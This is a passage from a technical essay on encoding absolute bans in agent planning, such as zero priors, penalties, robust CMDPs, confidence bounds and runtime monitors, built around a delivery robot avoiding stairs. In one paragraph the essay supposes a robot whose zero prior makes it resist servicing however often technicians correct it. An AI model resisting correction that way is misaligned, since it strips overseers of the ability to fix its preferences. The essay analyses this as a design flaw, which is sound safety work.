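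To rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence, the robot needs 299 trips without a fall, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. But zero falls in 20 trips and zero falls in 20,000 both give Q(fall) = 0, and neither the expected-log objective nor the risk term includes the number of trips behind the estimate.

A robot that plans with raw frequencies keeps using the short route until its first fall, which happens on the hundredth trip on average. After that it never uses the route again, because a frequency above zero can shrink but can't return to zero. The ban therefore prevents only repeat falls on a route. If the robot learns about each staircase separately and regularly passes forty dangerous ones, it will probably fall about forty times.

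Mistaken records are just as permanent. If the tilt sensor gives one false alarm in a thousand trips, the robot will eventually record a fall on the long route as well, and then it will have no permitted route left.

Both mistakes are serious because the robot's decision changes abruptly at an estimated risk of zero. The next table shows the probability that the robot takes the short route at different estimates of the risk, under the expected-log objective with γ = 1. In the last column, a penalty of 200 per fall replaces the zero prior.

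| Estimated chance of a fall | Zero in P* | Penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One in a million | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.07 |

A small error in the agent's estimate causes a small error in behaviour under the penalty, but under the zero prior an error of one in a million changes the decision completely. The difference between a 0.1% risk and a 2% risk does not affect the decision under the zero prior.

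### Why unfamiliar plans can look good

If the preference for a bad outcome is close to zero but not zero, a plan whose results the agent knows poorly can score better than one whose results it knows well. Torresan and colleagues found this in an experiment published in December 2025. Agents with hard or soft preferences had to get from the top left square of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right. They could see where they were but had to learn where each move led, although every move had a fixed result. The researchers ran ten agents of each kind, with and without intermediate targets, for 200 episodes of five steps. Planning four moves ahead in four directions gives 256 policies, of which only six reach the goal, by moving down twice and right twice in some order.

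Agents with intermediate targets and hard preferences soon settled on one of the six and kept to it. Some agents with intermediate targets and soft preferences still failed in several episodes after the seventeenth, when the main learning phase was over. Agents without intermediate targets improved at first, but their success rate fell sharply around episode 50. It quickly recovered, and at least 60% of them then reached the goal in most episodes. Over the whole experiment, these agents spent 15.0% of their time on the goal square with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. The maximum was 20%, because the goal is four moves from the start and an episode has five steps.

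Much of the problem comes from the risk term. In agents without intermediate targets, a few policies that missed the goal came to have lower risk than the six that reached it. The agents had rarely tried these policies, so they spread their predictions for them over many squares. In KL divergence, a spread-out prediction is closer to a preference concentrated on the goal than a confident prediction of some other square is.

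The arithmetic is short. Suppose that the hard preferences give each of the eight other squares a probability of 0.001 and the goal 0.992. The risk for a single step is then:

- certain to be on the goal: ln(1/0.992) = 0.008
- certain to be on another square: ln(1/0.001) = 6.91
- equally likely to be on any of the nine squares: 3.94

The third figure is lower than the second because the spread-out prediction has an entropy of ln 9, which lowers the figure by 2.20, and a one-in-nine chance of being on the goal, which lowers it by another 0.77.

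Even a perfect policy spends its first three steps off the goal, so its total risk is 3 × 6.91 + 0.008, or 20.7. A policy whose results are completely unknown at all four steps scores 4 × 3.94, or 15.8, so it looks better. Intermediate targets remove this advantage, because a policy that meets all four targets scores about 0.03, while the unknown policy still scores 15.8.

Two other parts of the method kept the agents from failing altogether. The agents also scored each policy by how well it explained what they had observed, which counted against unfamiliar policies. They chose the action with the most support across all policies, so one badly scored policy rarely decided the move. Torresan and colleagues also see a benefit, because the low risk agents assign to unfamiliar policies leads them to try those policies and learn what they do. The agents without intermediate targets eventually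 discovered all six paths to the goal.

Suppose the eight other squares had a preference of exactly zero. Without intermediate targets, every policy would have infinite risk, even the six good ones, because each spends three steps on forbidden squares. With intermediate targets, the right policy would have zero risk once the agent had learned the moves perfectly. Until then, the agent's predictions would still be spread out, so the right policy would also have infinite risk and the agent would have no scores to guide its learning.

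No square in the experiment was forbidden the way the staircase is. To see how unfamiliarity affects a ban, suppose eight squares are equally preferred and the ninth is forbidden. A familiar policy that is certain to end on a permitted square has a risk of ln 8, or 2.08. An unfamiliar policy might end on any of the nine squares with equal probability.

| Preference for the forbidden square | Risk of the familiar, safe policy | Risk of the unfamiliar policy |
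|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.08 | 0.42 |
| 10^-7 | 2.08 | 1.44 |
| 10^-16 | 2.08 | 3.74 |
| 0 | 2.08 | ∞ |

In the first two rows, the agent prefers an 11% chance of entering the forbidden square to certain safety, because the entropy credit outweighs the penalty. It stops favoring the unfamiliar policy only when its preference for that square falls below about 3 × 10^-10. With a true zero, the agent avoids anything it doesn't know well, which protects it but also prevents it from ever finding out whether an unfamiliar route is safe.

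### A hazard in an unknown place

Sometimes an agent can only learn where a hazard is by risking it. Sajid and colleagues simulated an agent on a frozen lake, also a grid of nine squares, with a Frisbee on one square and a hole on another. The agent knew the two squares but not which one had the hole, and it could find out only by stepping onto one of them.

The agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, in about three moves each, when it had a preference for the Frisbee and an equally strong preference against the hole. It could take the first gamble because the penalty was finite. When the researchers removed only the preference for the Frisbee, the agent avoided both squares until time ran out at 15 moves. Giving the hole zero prior probability would have the same effect even on an agent that wanted the Frisbee, because each square has a 50% chance of being the hole at the start, which makes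 the risk of every path to the Frisbee infinite.

In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the Frisbee and the hole five times in 500 episodes, without warning. The active inference agent recovered from each swap after a single episode and averaged 98.9 points out of 100, or 5.5 failures per run. That is the number expected if it fell into the hole once after each swap and had a 50% chance of falling in during the first episode.

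If twenty successful episodes had made the agent completely certain of the hole's position, a zero prior would still have allowed the move that ended in the hole. If the agent had kept even a one-in-a-billion doubt, the zero prior would have prevented these falls, but it would also have stopped the agent from collecting the Frisbee in every episode when the path was safe.

### Zeros that evidence can't change

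Complete certainty causes a further problem, because no evidence can undo it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If an agent gives a hypothesis H a prior probability of zero, the probability of H stays at zero after the agent updates on any evidence that it thought possible. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the advice to avoid such priors, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

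A designer may set some probabilities in the transition model to zero based on a building plan. If the plan omits a staircase and the robot falls down it, the robot has observed an event E to which its model gave probability zero. Bayes' rule then gives 0/0, so the robot can't use it to correct the model.

The standard scheme doesn't update the preference distribution, but the rule matters if the agent is supposed to learn what its designer wants. Suppose the designer forbids the state "lying on its side" and forgets that technicians lay the robot on its side to service it. If the robot gives zero prior probability to the hypothesis that this state is acceptable, it will resist servicing no matter how often the technicians correct it. Ten corrections would be enough if the prior were 10^-16 and each correction were 100 times more likely if the state is acceptable than if it isn't. Together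 they would multiply the odds that it is acceptable by 10^20, bringing them to 10,000 to 1 in favour.

If designers want a ban that the agent can't reason its way out of, they have to find their own mistakes and need a way to edit the preferences by hand.

Uncertainty about what is forbidden can also rule out acceptable outcomes. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its designer meant to forbid late arrivals as well as falls. If it averages the log-preferences over the two possibilities, a late arrival scores minus infinity, and the robot has no permitted route. If it averages the probabilities instead, the preference for a late arrival drops only from 0.2 to 0.1998. But averaging the probabilities also weakens real bans. If the robot were 99.9% sure that falls were forbidden and thought there was a 0.1% chance that they were as acceptable as late arrivals, the averaged preference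 for a fall would be 0.0002. That is a penalty of 8.5, far below the 144 needed to keep the robot off the stairs.

### Preferences learned by counting

Another way of learning preferences has the opposite defect because it loses a zero immediately. The agents of Sajid and colleagues can learn preferences by counting outcomes, so the more often an agent experiences an outcome, the more it prefers it. The researchers gave every outcome a starting count of 1 and gave the agents no other preferences. Agents that happened to find the hole first came to prefer holes, and those that found the Frisbee first came to prefer Frisbees. An agent that also learned about its environment explored at first, but went straight to the hole after five trials.

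The researchers don't regard this as a malfunction, because they define success for an active inference agent as behaving consistently over time. They accept that this is undesirable if the designer has a particular task in mind.

Their agents' counts all started at 1, so no outcome had a probability of zero. Suppose the delivery robot starts with counts of 8 for fast, 2 for late and 0 for a fall, which reproduce the original preferences. A strict Bayesian update would be undefined after a fall, for the same reason as with the missing staircase, but software that only adds to the counts keeps running. After one fall, the counts are 8, 2 and 1, and P*(fall) is 1/11. The penalty for a fall drops from infinity to 2.4, and the robot takes the short route with a probability of 0.81.

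Larger starting counts barely slow the loss of the penalty. With 8,000 and 2,000 instead of 8 and 2, the penalty after one fall is 9.2. Keeping it above 144 would take a total count of about 10^62. The penalty shrinks even faster if the robot counts every time step and can't get up. After twelve steps on the floor, the counts are 8, 2 and 12, which makes falling the robot's most preferred outcome. A designer who wants both learned preferences and a ban should therefore keep the ban in a separate mask that learning can't change.

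### Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

Moral philosophers have met the same difficulty in theories that forbid certain acts absolutely. Smith and Jackson (2006) raised it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a story about two skiers, and *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, by Tarsney, retells it. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing the innocent. You don't know whether the skiers are attacking on purpose or are unaware of the danger they are causing.

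Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways for such a theory to handle risk, each of which matches one of the planning methods. The theory can forbid any act with some chance of breaking the rule, as a zero under the expected-log objective does. It can forbid only acts that are certain to break the rule, just as exact conditioning excludes a route completely only when a fall is certain. Or it can forbid acts whose chance of breaking the rule exceeds a threshold, as a chance constraint does.

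Huemer finds problems both with allowing no risk of breaking a rule and with applying a rule only when a violation is certain. Almost every act has some chance of breaking almost any rule, so allowing no risk forbids nearly everything. For example, someone who must never break a promise can't do anything that might break a forgotten one. This is another form of the smoothing problem. Almost nothing is certain, so a rule that applies only to certain violations hardly ever applies. Huemer illustrates both problems with criminal trials. A court that must never punish an innocent person can either convict nobody or accept a standard of proof under which it will almost certainly punish some innocent people in the long run.

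Thresholds can give inconsistent verdicts when risks combine. Suppose the theory permits shooting a skier if the chance that he is innocent is below 10%, and for each of two skiers the chance is 9%, independently. The theory permits each shooting considered separately, but it forbids the two together because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. The planner that accepts two errands separately but refuses them as a single trip is inconsistent in the same way.

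Tarsney replies that the theory should judge each choice by itself. If you could fire a separate bullet at each skier, then shooting both is permissible, even with one bullet, because it carries out two separate choices. He admits the awkward consequence that firing the same bullet is forbidden if the only possible shot would hit both skiers, because it is then a single choice with a 17% risk.

A threshold also seems arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be fine and a 28% chance strictly forbidden. Tarsney answers this with stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, you would rather go to a game than help a friend paint her house, but you may have promised to help. Keeping a promise is worth plus infinity and breaking one minus infinity.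 Without a promise, the game is worth 20 and painting 5. If the chance that you promised is 50%, both options have a 50% chance of a value of at least 20, and painting is more likely to reach the levels of 5 and plus infinity, so painting dominates. At 49%, the game is slightly more likely to reach 20, and neither option dominates.

So the threshold is 0.5 without anyone having chosen it. Tarsney concedes that this looks far too lenient for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and he treats it as a minimum standard that other principles could tighten.

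The argument gives the delivery robot even less protection. It works only if keeping the rule is worth more than anything else at stake, though that value can be finite. The robot has no such preference, because it values a safe but late arrival less than a fast one. The long route has no chance of a fast arrival, so it doesn't dominate the short route unless a fall on the short route is certain. However, Tarsney reports that the threshold can come arbitrarily close to zero if an agent is unsure enough about other things that affect the value of its options.

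In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith objects that an infinite penalty can't rank risky options. In his example, it would give a doctor no reason to prefer a drug with a 0.00000001 chance of killing the patient to one with a 0.2 chance. Smith proposes measuring value along several separate dimensions and ignoring sufficiently small ("de minimis") risks, but he warns that ignoring them could undermine the whole framework. The robot's case shows one danger. If the designer ignores risks below 0.001 and the model lists a fall from each of twenty stairs as a separate outcome, a 1% risk of falling becomes twenty risks of 0.0005, which are all ignored. The designer can prevent this by adding up the probabilities of the forbidden outcomes before applying the threshold.

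Smith's solution is to define a negligible risk by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. An engineer could read this as a rule to plan for ordinary failures, such as a wet floor, and ignore those that would need an extraordinary explanation. This avoids choosing a number, but somebody still has to decide what counts as normal.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes a theory called Filtered Maximization, in which the agent first removes every act whose expected "duty value" is too low and then picks the act with the highest expected value from the rest. This is close to a CMDP with a budget for broken duties, and as in a CMDP, the designer still has to decide how large the budget should be.

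Huemer also considers keeping an absolute rule but avoiding paralysis by forbidding only what the agent can be sure about. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is always wrong to harm the innocent intentionally, but it may be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect. A pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but he seems to know whether he intends it to. Huemer doubts that people can be certain even of their own intentions. There is no such uncertainty about which action a planner has selected, so an absolute ban on specific actions doesn't forbid everything. But as with the action mask, the outcome that the ban is meant to prevent can still happen.

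### Planning for a set of models

A designer who doesn't trust a single model can plan for several at once. A robust CMDP replaces the transition model with a set U of models that might be true and requires the policy to stay within its budget under all of them:

maximise the lowest J(π, P) over all P in U, subject to J_c(π, P) ≤ d for every P in U

Suppose the robot's data are compatible with any chance of a fall between 0.005 and 0.02 on the short route, and the long route is known to be safe. With a budget of 0.005, the robot has to assume the worst figure, 0.02, so it may take the short route on at most 25% of trips. With a single estimate of 0.01, it could have taken it on 50%. Because the robot doesn't know the risk more exactly, its average reward falls from −0.915 to about −1.26.

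When d = 0, the designer can collect every transition that is possible in at least one model and run the deletion test on the result. Any policy that passes is safe under every model. This corrects the raw-frequency mistake, because the robot no longer treats an untested route as safe. But it makes the smoothing mistake worse, because the test forbids the long route if a fall there is possible in even one model.

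The shape of the set also matters. Designers often let the worst case vary independently from state to state, which keeps the calculation manageable but can overstate the risk. Suppose a robot passes ten landings, exactly one of which is wet, and has a 1% chance of falling on the wet one. The real risk is 1%, but a set that treats the landings independently includes a model in which all ten are wet and the risk is 9.6%. A planner with a 5% limit would reject the route even though its real risk is well within that limit.

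None of this helps if the true model lies outside the set. For example, a set built from trips on dry days contains no model of an icy entrance, so the guarantee doesn't cover icy entrances.

### Putting a bound on the risk

Instead of using a set of models, the designer can compute an upper confidence bound on the chance of a fall and allow a route only if the bound is below a limit ε. After n trips without a fall, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

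| Limit on the risk | Trips without a fall needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Unlike a raw frequency, the bound distinguishes 20 clean trips from 20,000. One fall raises the number of trips needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473, whereas a zero in P* would exclude the route for good. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that trips alone can't establish a ban with no tolerance, so the designer has to either state an ε or show by some physical argument that a fall can't happen.

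If the route really has a 1% risk of a fall, 299 trials will cause about three falls on average, so the designer should run them where a fall does no harm. A bound from simulated trials, however, applies only to the simulator.

Testing many routes makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. If a hundred routes all have a risk just over 1%, about five of them will pass by getting through 299 trips without a fall. To keep the chance of approving any bad route below 5%, the designer can require 99.95% confidence for each, which takes 757 clean trips per route.

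The bound also assumes that future trips resemble the past ones. The language models in *The Weakest Link* kept to their limit in nearly all training answers but broke it more often on test questions. Similarly, if a robot made its 299 trips in summer, the bound may not hold in the first frost.

### Watching for violations

Because conditions change, the designer can have a monitor compare the model's predictions with events while the robot works. An exact zero makes an error easier to recognize. If the model gives falls a probability of zero and a fall happens, the model is wrong, and the robot can stop using the route at once. If the model had predicted one fall in 10,000 trips, a single fall could be either a model error or bad luck.

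But a monitor that detects only falls acts too late to prevent them, so it works better if it tracks a milder, more frequent event. Suppose the robot recovers from twenty slips for every fall. A route with a 1% risk of falling then produces a slip on about 20% of trips, and the monitor has a 95% chance of detecting one within 14 trips, compared with 299 for a fall. The designer has to check that slips predict falls, because a polished floor might cause many harmless slips and a loose stair might cause a fall with no slip beforehand.

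Monitors also raise false alarms. If the monitor checks the robot a hundred times per trip and is wrong once in a thousand checks, it interrupts 9.5% of safe trips. Requiring two alarms in a row would nearly eliminate these interruptions if the errors are independent. But the robot would then react one check later, which may be too late to stop safely on a staircase.
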